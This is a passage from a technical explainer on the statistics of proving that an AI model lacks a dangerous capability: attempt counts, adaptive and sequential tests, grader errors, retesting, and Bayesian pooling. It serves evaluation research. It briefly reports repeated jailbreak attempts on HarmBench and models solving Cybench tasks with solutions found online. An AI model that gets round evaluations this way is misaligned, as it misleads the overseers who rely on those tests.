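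Now suppose the model can't do any of the tasks. Each failure adds 0.01005 to the evidence that a task's success rate is below 1%, so each task takes about 298 attempts and all 50 take about 14,900. At an alpha of 5%, the exact lower limits from Kaufmann and colleagues are slightly smaller, at 18 attempts for the previous case and 13,200 for this one. Adaptive testing therefore can't reduce the fixed test's 14,950 attempts by much in this case.

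A task takes even more attempts to rule out when its success rate is close to the threshold. A task with a 0.5% success rate takes about 1,940 attempts, over six times as many as one the model never solves. If the other 49 tasks have success rates of zero, the most efficient method makes about 12% of its attempts on that task.

### The cost of finding the solvable task

The figure of 21 attempts applies only if the evaluator already knows which task to try. If one task in 50 has a 10% success rate and the rest have zero, an evaluator who picks tasks at random will need 500 attempts on average to get the first success. With five such tasks, the average falls to 100. Finding a task the model can do can therefore take far more attempts than confirming that it can do it, although both together still take far fewer than ruling out all 50 tasks.

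Kaufmann and colleagues prove that even the best method must sometimes try every task, unless it has a reason to favour some of them from the start. But for 50 tasks, their formula gives a positive minimum only when the error probability is below 1 in 250,000. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) gives sharper upper and lower limits, which match except for logarithmic factors. The limits in their earlier *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2025) nearly matched only when a single task exceeded the threshold. The number of attempts needed for ruling in is the number needed to find one such task plus the number needed to confirm it, and finding one takes fewer attempts as more tasks exceed the threshold.

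Li and Cheung's method runs several searches in parallel, on random subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full set of tasks. If many tasks are solvable, a small subset probably contains one, and the search there finds it quickly. Only the search over the full set can establish that no task exceeds the threshold. A search over a subset has to continue even when there is strong evidence that nothing in that subset is solvable.

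An evaluator who only wants to show that some task's success rate is above 1% doesn't have to identify that task. The highest rate is never below the average, so convincing evidence that the pooled rate across several tasks is above 1% is enough. Kaufmann and colleagues combine the results for the tasks that look most solvable, which lets them stop sooner when several tasks are above the threshold. In their simulations, this usually worked better than judging each task separately.

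### Murphy sampling

Ruling in calls for concentrating on one task, and ruling out calls for spreading attempts over all of them, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance which will be necessary. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a method that adjusts by itself. They call it Murphy sampling, after Murphy's law, because it always assumes the worst. For success rates, it works like this:

1. For each task, keep a probability distribution over its possible success rates. It starts from a prior, and every attempt updates it.
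2. Draw one possible rate for each task from these distributions.
3. If none of the drawn rates is above the threshold, discard them all and draw again. Repeat until at least one is above it.
4. Make one attempt at the task with the highest drawn rate, then return to step 1.

If one task's success rate is above the threshold, the distribution for that task soon concentrates above the threshold. Nearly every draw then includes a rate above the threshold for that task, so the method keeps trying it. If every task's rate is below the threshold, step 3 keeps only unusual draws. The high rates in these draws usually belong to the tasks with the weakest evidence against a rate above the threshold, so the method tries those tasks next. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that in both cases the share of attempts given to each task converges to the most efficient share.

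Leaving out step 3 gives Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. It puts most attempts into whichever task looks most solvable, even when every task is below the threshold, so too few go to the other tasks that the evaluator still has to rule out. In simulations with five options, all on the safe side of the threshold, it did far worse than Murphy sampling.

The prior in step 1 matters less here than in a Bayesian estimate of the success rate. The evaluator uses it only to choose which tasks to try, so a poor prior wastes attempts. A separate stopping rule keeps the probability of false clearance below alpha however the evaluator chooses the tasks.

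### Checking whether any task is bad

*A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) was motivated by medical imaging. Raman spectroscopy can help diagnose cancer, but it takes one to ten seconds per point, and an image may have 10,000 to 40,000 points. A doctor checking an image for cancer can stop as soon as one point is clearly cancerous, but has to check every point to conclude that there is none.

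The method uses two thresholds. It must flag the tasks if any success rate is at or above the upper threshold, and clear them if every rate is below the lower one. If the highest rate falls in between, either answer is acceptable. With only one threshold, a rate extremely close to it could take an almost unlimited number of attempts to classify. In an inability claim, p0 has to be the upper threshold, because the method may clear a task whose rate is between the two.

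After each attempt, the method calculates lower and upper confidence bounds on that task's success rate. If the lower bound reaches the lower threshold, the method raises the alarm and stops. If the upper bound falls below the upper threshold, it drops the task. When no tasks remain, it gives the all-clear. It stays with a task while the observed success rate is above a point between the two thresholds, and otherwise moves to the task with the weakest evidence that its success rate is below that point.

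Tabata and colleagues allow an error probability of alpha for wrongly dropping a task but only alpha/K for wrongly judging it bad, because only the claim that some task is dangerous needs a correction.

In a simulation of 100 tasks, with thresholds of 10% and 30% and an error probability of 1%, the method took 11,650 attempts on average when no task had a success rate above about 21%. It took 920 when one task did, and about 50 when 25 did.

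The method would be a poor choice at a 1% threshold, because its confidence bounds don't account for how little results vary when the success rate is near zero. With thresholds of 0.1% and 1%, the method would require about 81,000 straight failures to drop one of 50 tasks, compared with 299 for the exact calculation.

### When the developer may stop

The usual tests are valid only if the developer fixes the number of attempts in advance. At a threshold of 1%, a task passes with no successes in 299 attempts, at most one in 473, at most two in 628 or at most three in 773. If the developer chooses one of these tests before starting, a task with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer instead starts with 299 attempts and extends to the next longer test whenever the task doesn't pass, that chance rises to about 11% over the four tests. With no limit on the number of extensions,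 the task would eventually pass with certainty. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that ordinary p-values are unsuitable when people keep checking the results.

Stopping early because the model has succeeded doesn't create this problem, since the developer then doesn't claim that the model lacks the capability. A developer who needs 299 failures at every task can try each of the 50 tasks once per round and stop at the first success. If the model's success rate is 10% on one task and zero on the rest, the first success takes about 475 attempts on average.

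A developer who wants to decide during testing when to clear a task needs a test that is valid whenever they stop. Such tests often use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A bettor who starts with $1 in a fair game, and can't go into debt, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the winnings reach $20, no matter how often they check the results.

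For a single task, the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at least 1%. If the developer bets that it is zero, each failure multiplies the winnings by 1/0.99 and a success reduces them to zero. The winnings pass $20 at the 299th straight failure, so checking after every attempt requires no more attempts than fixing the number in advance. But after one success, that bet can never clear the task.

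A success loses less of the winnings if the bet is on a rate of 0.1%. Each success then divides the winnings by ten, and each failure multiplies them by 0.999/0.99. This is the sequential test from the previous section, which needs 332 failures if there are no successes. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this kind of bet is equivalent to the sequential test Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, but without Wald's rule for stopping in favour of the null hypothesis.

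The developer has to choose each bet before seeing the result of the attempt. A stopping rule that doesn't require a guess about the true rate needs more attempts. The one Kaufmann and colleagues propose would take well over 1,000 consecutive failures to clear a task at 1%. Their simulations of the rule produced no errors, which suggests that it is stricter than necessary.

For the all-tasks claim, the developer can place a separate bet on each task, work through the tasks in any order and make the claim once all 50 bets have reached $20. As with the fixed test, this needs no correction.

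Zhou and colleagues apply betting to audits that look for a group of inputs on which an AI system performs too badly. One test used a system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, so it needed fewer notes than auditors with a fixed plan to show that the system fell short of an 83% standard in some of them.

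Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. In simulations with questions from the science benchmark GPQA, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed systems with a real weakness because they rarely sampled the questions that would have exposed it. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing shows a system has no such weakness only if the audit is long enough and the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that existed. They also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up the search budget.

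## Why harmless models fail more often as tasks are added

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts at each of the 50 tasks has a success rate one hundredth of the 1% threshold, so the all-tasks claim is true of it. But the developer can make the claim only if the model fails all 14,950 attempts, which happens with probability 0.9999^14,950, or about 22%. The other 78% of the time, the model succeeds at least once and the test gives a false alarm.

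On any single task, the model has no successes in its 299 attempts 97% of the time. Each added task is another chance for a stray success.

| Tasks | Attempts in all | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2,990 | 26% |
| 50 | 14,950 | 78% |
| 100 | 29,900 | 95% |

The chance of false clearance, by contrast, stays at or below 5% however many tasks there are. A model would need a success rate as low as about 1 in 290,000 on every task to pass the 50-task test 95% of the time.

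Drug trials have the same problem when a treatment must work on every measure. In an example from *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, a trial with an 80% chance of showing an effect on each of two independent measures has only a 64% chance of showing both. A larger trial can bring that chance back to 80%, but it takes more resources and may be impossible for a rare disease.

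### Permitting a fixed number of successes

The Lehmann theorem that Berger cites implies that no other rule can solve this problem with the same number of attempts. The developer has to make more attempts, and can then permit a few successes.

If the developer permits c successes per task, n has to be large enough that a task at the threshold would rarely produce so few:

P(0 successes) + P(1 success) + ... + P(c successes) ≤ alpha.

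The probability of exactly j successes is C(n, j) × p0^j × (1 - p0)^(n - j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n attempts succeed. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010) provides code that solves this for the US Army's reliability tests. For example, after 29 runs without a failure, or 46 runs with one, testers can state with 95% confidence that a system works at least 90% of the time.

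With a 1% threshold and one success allowed, each task needs 473 attempts. A task at the threshold then has a 0.9% chance of no successes and a 4.1% chance of exactly one, for a total of 5.0%. The table shows how often the 50-task test raises a false alarm for two harmless models, one with a 0.01% success rate on every task and one with 0.1%.

| Successes permitted per task | Attempts per task | Attempts in all | False alarms at 0.01% | False alarms at 0.1% |
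|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 14,950 | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 473 | 23,650 | 5.3% | 99% |
| 2 | 628 | 31,400 | 0.2% | 73% |
| 3 | 773 | 38,650 | Under 0.01% | 33% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 52,450 | Under 0.01% | 3.7% |

Allowing one success per task helps the first model so much because that model averages only 0.047 successes in 473 attempts at a task. It succeeds at least twice on a given task about 0.1% of the time, so the chance of this happening on any of 50 tasks is about 5%. Berger's proof applies to every row because each task still has a valid test at the 5% level. Since the allowance is per task, a model could succeed once on each of the 50 tasks and still pass.

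How many successes to permit depends on which models the developer wants to pass. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013) advises US military testers to name two levels of performance, one that should pass and one that should fail. If they name only one, products clearly better than required will often fail the test. In the paper's example, the requirement is a failure rate of at most 10%, and testers accept the system if it fails no more than once in 50 tests. A system with a failure rate of 5%, half the limit, passes only 28% of the time. In an inability claim, p0 is the level that should fail. If the developer wants a model with a 0.01% success rate to pass, permitting one success is enough. For a model with a 0.1% success rate, the developer must permit five successes and run more than three times the original number of attempts.

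The developer has to choose the row before testing, because extending a test after a success gives a task at the threshold another chance to pass. For example, moving from the first row to the second after one success raises that task's chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

A developer can legitimately extend testing if they plan the extension in advance and account for it in the error rate. For example, they could make 350 attempts at each task and clear the task if all of them fail. If exactly one succeeds, they would make another 164 attempts and clear the task only if all of those fail. A task with a success rate at the threshold passes this test 5.0% of the time. For the model with a 0.01% success rate, the chance of a false alarm is 5.6%, about the same as when the developer makes 473 attempts per task and allows one success. The extension reduces the average total from 23,650 attempts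 to about 17,800.

### When the grader is wrong

Some successes are scoring errors. If an automated grader wrongly passes 0.1% of failed attempts, a model that can't do any of the tasks will still score about 15 successes in 14,950 attempts, and its chance of passing the original test is about one in three million. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that when a language model grades the attempts, high agreement with human raters does not make statistics based on its scores trustworthy.

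This grader has the same effect as a true success rate of 0.1%, so the developer could compensate by allowing five successes per task and making 52,450 attempts. Checking 15 successes by hand takes much less work.

Such checks do find invalid successes. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed transcripts of models attempting 40 capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task using a solution it found online, and one in which o3 had. These successes are poor evidence that a model could break into a system with no published solution, but the developer should decide how to count such cases before seeing which tasks the rule would affect.

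A reviewer who knows that one more success will defeat the claim may also be tempted to reject a genuine success. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a procedure that would help prevent this. In an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers judged each suspect task for themselves from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They passed disagreements on for further review. A developer could review successes in the same way, mixing in some failures so that the reviewers don't know how the grader scored each attempt.

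Reviewing only the successes can't correct answers wrongly graded as failures. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and passed 62.1% of them. Human raters checked the grades and judged 72.0% of the answers correct. The grader had wrongly accepted 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. Checking only the answers it passed would have lowered the success rate to 61.2%, further from the human raters' 72.0%.

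To work out what missed successes do to an inability test, let s be the share of real successes that the grader passes, and f the share of real failures that it wrongly passes. The rate of recorded successes at a task with true success rate p is then

s × p + f × (1 - p).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for p to estimate the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses it to adjust the threshold to f + (s - f) × p0. If careful review removes every false success, f is zero and the adjusted threshold is s × p0. With a grader that detects 85% of real successes, like the one in *Beyond Case Law*, a 1% threshold falls to 0.85%, and each task needs 351 straight failures instead of 299. If the grader detects only half, each task needs 598.

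These figures assume that the grader misses the same share of successes on every task. If it recognises 90% overall because it works perfectly on 45 tasks and rejects every correct solution to the other five, failures on those five are no evidence that the model can't do them, however many there are. Coding benchmarks have contained tasks nearly this bad. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, so they rejected many solutions that worked. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention.

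The developer therefore needs to estimate s for each task. The usual method, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also follows, is to have humans label a sample of attempts and count how many of the real successes the grader passed. But a model that lacks the capability produces no real successes, so the developer has to get them elsewhere, for instance from human experts or from the same model with heavy hints. If the grader passes 59 out of 59 independent solutions to a task, s is at least 95% for solutions of that kind, with 95% confidence. The solutions should differ from one another, because a grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject an unusual one that works. The uncertainty in s also has to fit within the 5% error allowed for the whole claim.

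Reading failed attempts can reveal further problems. A review of 6,390 transcripts in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found refusals and faults in tool use. Such runs fail without showing that the task was too hard. If a tenth of the runs on a task are invalid, the developer needs about 333 to get 299 valid ones. Reading 14,950 transcripts closely is impractical, but reviewers can read a random sample from every task. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* discusses AI tools that can search the rest.

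### Why the top observed rate is too high

Suppose all 50 tasks have a true success rate of 1%, and the developer makes 100 attempts at each. The highest observed rate will probably be 3% or more. Its most likely value is 4%, and its average is 3.8%. It exceeds the true maximum of 1% because, among 50 tasks, chance will usually raise at least one observed rate well above its true rate.

Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that it is worst when many candidates are close together. If the model solved one task half the time and never solved the others, that task would rank first because its true rate was highest, and its observed rate would have almost no bias.

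An evaluator who ignores the effect can raise a false alarm. Four successes in 100 attempts at a single task would give a 95% lower bound of 1.4% on its success rate, which would seem to put the rate above the threshold. The evaluator can use Bonferroni's correction to allow for having picked the top task out of 50, which reduces the bound to 0.43%. This is an example of the general approach in Zrnic and Fithian of calculating bounds that hold for all the candidates together and then using the bound for the top one. Their own method makes a smaller correction when fewer candidates are close to the top. The upper bound on the maximum needs no correction, because a lucky result on one task can only make it higher than necessary.

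Fresh attempts remove the bias from the estimate. If the developer makes another 100 attempts at the task that scored 4%, the model will succeed once on average, because the new results played no part in choosing the task. Pooling the old and new attempts would bring back some of the bias, giving an estimate of about 2.5%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a version that splits the existing data, using one part to choose the winner and the other to estimate its value. This makes the interval wider because each part is smaller. Statistical models can also reduce the bias by pulling extreme estimates towards the average.

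The fresh estimate is unbiased for the chosen task, but that task may not be the most solvable one. If one task has a success rate of 2% and the other 49 have 1%, the 2% task will score higher than all the others only about 8% of the time after 100 attempts at each. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, addresses the same problem in comparing algorithms by selecting every candidate within a calculated margin of the leader, so that the group contains the true best with a stated confidence. A developer who can run more attempts should similarly retest several of the leading tasks.

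### Retesting until a task passes

A developer can use fresh attempts to estimate a task's success rate, but the earlier successes still count. If the developer could discard them and keep restarting the test, a task whose success rate is at the threshold would eventually pass.

Some drug manufacturers have kept retesting failed batches until they passed. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this practice "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. A manufacturer should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. A retest can replace the original result only if an investigation clearly identifies a laboratory error. Otherwise the manufacturer must report and consider every result. It also can't use an average to hide a failing result. If a batch must measure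 between 90% and 110% and the results are 89%, 90% and 91%, the average is within the limits, but the two retests tend to confirm the first result.

These rules suit inability tests well. The developer can discard a run because a server crashed, but should do so whether the run succeeded or failed, and should record it. Luck is not a reason to discard a success, because the success rate already measures how often the model gets lucky.

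The FDA sometimes allows a manufacturer to release a batch after one unexplained failure, such as a first result of 89.5% followed by seven close to 99%. The batch has only one true strength, so seven consistent measurements suggest that the first was a mistake. In an AI test, however, later failures don't suggest that an earlier success was a mistake, because a model with a 1% success rate will normally fail many times after a real success.

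Retraining a model can also amount to just repeating the test. A developer whose model fails may change the model and test the new version, which is reasonable if the change removed the capability. But if ten successive versions all have a 1% success rate on one task and never solve the others, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Outsiders can take this into account if the developer reports how many versions it tested.

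### Which error to favour

The case for a strict test is that a false clearance exposes the public to an attack, while a false alarm only costs the developer money or delays a release. The FDA similarly tells drug manufacturers to err on the side of caution when deciding whether to release a batch after an unexplained failure.

Critics reply that strictness also causes problems. A history of the drug-testing rules in BioPharm International calls testing into compliance the most significant abuse of statistics in the field, but argues that a 1993 court case against Barr Laboratories and the FDA's later actions turned a minor problem into a major one. If a test stopped 78% of AI models that are a hundred times below the threshold, developers and regulators would soon stop trusting it. They would get used to explaining alarms away and might dismiss a real one.

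*Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* (Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich, 2022) proposes loosening the individual tests when a drug must work on every measure. The FDA's rule for such drugs keeps each test at its usual level. If a drug works on neither of two measures and the results are independent, two tests at the 2.5% level would approve it only 0.06% of the time. Running each test at about the 16% level would raise that chance to the intended 2.5% and would reject fewer drugs that work.

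With 50 tasks and a 5% error, the same calculation puts each test at the 94% level, which takes only six attempts per task. That makes 300 attempts in total, and the test is the same as the one for the average rate. If one task has a success rate of 1% and the model never solves the others, the developer would make the all-tasks claim 94% of the time. Niehaus and colleagues say the right adjustment depends on how the test results are related, but it also depends on how many tasks are at the threshold, which the developer doesn't know.

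More attempts reduce false alarms without weakening the protection. Irregular's cryptographic challenge costs $3.81 a run. At that price, going from 299 attempts per task to 473 adds about $33,000 and cuts the false alarm rate for the model with a 0.01% success rate from 78% to about 5%. That is a small expense for a large AI developer, and much better than raising the 5% limit on false clearance. At the $40.18 a run of Irregular's network challenge, the extra cost is about $350,000, and for tasks that take days per attempt it could be prohibitive. In that case the developer may have to accept frequent false alarms, which are easier to tolerate if an alarm leads to stronger safeguards or further investigation instead of an automatic ban.

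A rule that permits no successes also gives developers a reason to leave tasks out, because a shorter list raises fewer false alarms. Regulators who adopt such a rule should therefore have someone other than the developer decide which tasks to include.

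## Statistical models that draw more from fewer attempts

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiBayES* that solving a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $300 an attempt, the 14,950 attempts in the 50-task test would cost about $4.5 million. Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from each attempt by sharing information between tasks, giving credit for partial progress, or sampling from an altered copy of the AI model in which rare successes are common.

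All of these methods need fewer attempts because they rely on assumptions. Sharing information across tasks gives an upper bound that holds only if the assumed spread of success rates is right. Credit for partial progress gives an upper bound only if every route to success passes through the chosen steps. Sampling from an altered copy of the model gives an estimate rather than an upper bound.

### Treating the tasks as one population

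A statistical model can share information between tasks by assuming that their success rates come from a common population. The simplest version uses a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), in which a rate of p has a probability density proportional to

p^(a - 1) × (1 - p)^(b - 1),

and the average rate is a/(a + b). Each task draws its success rate from this distribution, and its attempts then succeed at that rate. The resulting distribution of the number of successes is called beta-binomial.

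After s successes in n attempts, the updated distribution for the task's rate (the posterior) is Beta(a + s, b + n - s), with mean

(a + s) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore counts as a + b imaginary attempts, a of them successful. Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 1%, a task that the AI model solved in 3 of 30 attempts gets an estimate of 4/130, or 3.1%, instead of the observed 10%. For a task with no successes in 30 attempts, the estimate is 0.8% instead of zero.

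If the rates follow Beta(1, 99), this adjustment is right on average and corrects for the winner's curse. But if one task has an unusually high rate, the adjustment understates the rate that matters most. After 3 successes in 30 attempts, the posterior's 95% upper limit is 5.9%, while the Clopper-Pearson bound, which ignores the other tasks, is 23.9%. For a task with a true rate of 10%, the posterior limit after 30 attempts would be too low more than 97% of the time. The adjustment can still be right on average because, under the prior, only about one task in 34,000 has a rate that high.

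A hierarchical model estimates the population from the results on all the tasks instead of fixing a and b in advance. Statisticians call the effect partial pooling, since each task's estimate lies somewhere between its own result and the common average. Luettgau and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, built their HiBayES software for this kind of analysis, especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It works with the log-odds of success:

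successes at task i ~ Binomial(n, p_i), where ln(p_i / (1 - p_i)) ~ Normal(mu, sigma).

Here mu is the centre of the population and sigma is its spread. Both have their own priors, and a small sigma pulls the tasks close together.

One of their examples compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on coding and reasoning questions, using a prior that puts sigma at around 0.1. The model got 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. With 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers, there was enough data to override the prior easily. The gap between success rates of 1% and 10% is larger, at 2.4, but 30 attempts at one task would not be enough to override such a prior. A developer who copied these settings into an inability test would be assuming that no task has a success rate far above the others.

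Luettgau and colleagues argue that a stated prior is at least open to scrutiny, though they acknowledge that critics call the choice of prior subjective. They recommend checking what results the prior predicts before looking at the data. For an inability claim, this check should include how often the prior produces a task with a success rate above the threshold.

### Computing the maximum from joint draws

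The highest posterior mean among the tasks can be below the threshold even when the highest success rate is almost certainly above it. Suppose the AI model fails all 30 attempts at each of the 50 tasks, and the prior for each task's success rate is Beta(1, 99). Every task then has a posterior mean of 0.77%, below the 1% threshold. But each rate also has a 27% posterior probability of exceeding 1%, so at least one of the 50 almost certainly does.

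The right calculation uses joint draws from the posterior:

1. Draw a complete set of 50 success rates, along with the population's parameters if the model is hierarchical.
2. Record the highest rate in the set.
3. Repeat thousands of times, and take the value that 95% of the recorded maxima fall below.

In the example, the median of the maxima is 3.3% and the 95% limit is 5.2%. The draws have to be joint because uncertainty about the population affects every task at once. If the average rate is higher than it seems, all 50 rates are probably higher too.

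Taking the largest of the 50 separate 95% limits also fails here. Each limit is 2.3%, and the posterior probability that all 50 rates are below it is only 8%. The same method works for ordinary confidence bounds because the task with the highest rate is fixed, though unknown, and the bound only has to hold for that task. Under the posterior, any of the 50 tasks could have the highest rate.

Luettgau and colleagues say a hierarchical analysis needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single model estimates everything at once. For a claim about the highest success rate, this is true only if the developer uses the joint draws and the population assumption is sound.

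When calculated properly, the Bayesian claim can take more attempts than the ordinary test. Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, a single task needs 200 straight failures instead of 299 to bring the probability that it is within reach down to 5%. But for a 95% probability that all 50 tasks are below the threshold, each needs 586. Under this prior, about 18 of the 50 tasks are expected to be within reach before testing, and the failures have to make it unlikely that any of the 50 is.

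A more optimistic prior can make testing look unnecessary. Under Beta(1, 999), which has an average of 0.1%, the probability that all 50 tasks are below 1% is 99.8% before the first attempt. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, only reduces the attempts needed on a single task from 299 to 298. Nearly all of the possible saving in attempts therefore comes from the developer's beliefs about the population.

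### The upper tail

A claim about the highest success rate depends on the upper tail of the population, where the rare highly solvable tasks are. A few failures per task provide little evidence about that tail. Suppose the AI model fails six attempts at each of the 50 tasks, and consider two populations that each have an average success rate of 1%. In one, the rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution. In the other, one task in 20 has a success rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero.

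| | Beta(1, 99) | One task in 20 at 20%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 300 failures in 300 attempts | 5.3% | 15.3% |
| Probability afterwards that some task is above 10% | 0.08% | 50% |

Given the same failures, there is almost no chance of a highly solvable task under one assumption and an even chance under the other. The results can't establish which assumption is right, though they fit the more dangerous population nearly three times as well.

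Larger datasets give some idea of what real populations look like. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied seven Pythia language models on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, with 10,000 attempts per problem. They also studied attempts to get Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3 models to comply with 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, where the attackers stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts.

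On any one problem, the chance that k attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over the problems, success improves much more slowly, as

-ln(average chance of success within k attempts) ≈ a × k^(-b).

Here a and b are constants fitted to each AI model and are unrelated to the parameters of the beta distribution. The exponent b ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 for the Pythia models on MATH, and from 0.26 to 0.49 for text attacks on six commercial models. When b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the left-hand side.

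Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this pattern arises when the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(b - 1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only then. When b is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so many problems have tiny but nonzero success rates. Llama 3 8B did not follow the pattern because the attackers got it to comply with every prompt within their budget, so no group of nearly unbreakable prompts slowed the rise in the average success rate.

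This result describes the hardest problems, not the easiest ones, which an inability claim depends on. To fit the whole distribution, Schaeffer and colleagues used scaled versions of the beta distribution and the similar Kumaraswamy distribution. They added a parameter for the highest possible success rate because most of the observed distributions had a maximum well below 100%, such as 1% or 10%. This is reasonable for describing a benchmark, but it would be circular in a safety claim, because a fitted limit of 10% assumes that no task has a success rate above 10%.

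Their method does save a great deal of computation in estimating the exponent b, but b predicts how the average improves with more attempts, not the highest success rate across tasks. In tests on synthetic data, fitting the distribution of success rates gave b with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual curve fit, which they equate to using 100 to 10,000 times less computing. They also suspect that the distribution's shape comes partly from benchmark designers, who deliberately spread the difficulty of their problems, so a list of dangerous tasks drawn up for another purpose may not have the same shape.

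Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted similar curves with a beta distribution of failure rates, and found that an entirely different explanation fitted about as well when the number of attempts was large. In this alternative, the attempts at a task are correlated, so k attempts count as only

1 + 2^(-κ) + 3^(-κ) + ... + k^(-κ)

independent ones, where κ measures how quickly new attempts stop adding information. If κ were 0.5, 299 failures would be worth about 33, and the upper bound on the success rate would be 8.6% instead of 1%. A curve of average success can't show which explanation is right, so a developer who fits a population to one should check separately that the attempts are independent.

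### How alike the tasks are

Pooling helps most when tasks are similar, and often they aren't. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how much of the variation in agents' results comes from the tasks, the AI models, the agent software and their combinations. In its log-odds analysis, differences between tasks accounted for 72% to 77% of the variation on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the share was 28% to 34%. A hierarchical model fitted to tasks as different as SciCode's should estimate a large spread between tasks and pool very little, which is correct but saves few attempts.

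Most of the evidence for hierarchical models concerns averages and comparisons. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tested them against simpler methods, including one that resamples whole groups of results. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times as stable. Stability is useful in a comparison, but an estimate of the highest success rate can be stable because the prior keeps it from moving.

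Hong and colleagues used partial pooling in their trial of novices in a biology laboratory. They fitted models with and without pooling across the five tasks, and chose a pooled model that also allowed for differences in participants' skill because it best predicted results left out of the fit. This is a sensible way to choose a model for estimating the effect of AI on a typical task, but it is much less informative about the top of the distribution, since five tasks will rarely include an exceptional one.

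Other Bayesian methods provide rules for when to stop testing. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends sampling until the intervals around the estimates reach a chosen width, to rank AI models reliably, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) bases a similar rule on hierarchical models. A narrow interval is not enough for an inability claim, because pooling can narrow the interval for a barely tested task by using results from other tasks. The developer would then stop before learning whether that task is an exception.

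### Credit for partial progress

A failed run can still show how far the AI model got. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers proposed ways to use this information when they tested models for persuasion, hacking and the ability to copy themselves. If a model never completed a task, they divided the task into milestones, measured how often the model reached each one with the earlier ones already completed, and multiplied these rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task.

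Testing a task's milestones separately makes better use of the attempts. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, so that the whole task succeeds once in 400 runs. Out of 100 runs of the whole task, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. In a simulation of this case, testing each milestone separately 100 times gave an estimate with 9.5 times less variance than running the whole task.

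Milestones can also support a true upper bound. If a model has to pass two milestones in order, its success rate on the whole task can reach 1% only if its rate at one or both of them is at least 10%. Ruling out a 10% rate at either milestone with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures at each, or 58 in all, compared with 299 at the complete task. Berger's argument applies, so the two tests need no correction for multiple testing.

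But the bound is valid only if there is no way around the milestones. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet comes close to meeting this condition, because it is hard to see how anyone could generate an address without first getting the software and creating a wallet. Fixing several bugs in a program does not, because a model can fix them in any order.

Researchers later tested the method on ten small tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The estimates were mostly accurate when a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order. But when only the final answer counted, as it would for an attacker, the success rate exceeded the method's upper limit on seven of the ten tasks. The models had skipped steps, guessed intermediate answers or taken routes the designers had not foreseen, such as working in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour.

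| Task | Correct final answers in 100 runs | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a small program | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 39% (48%) | 0.4% |
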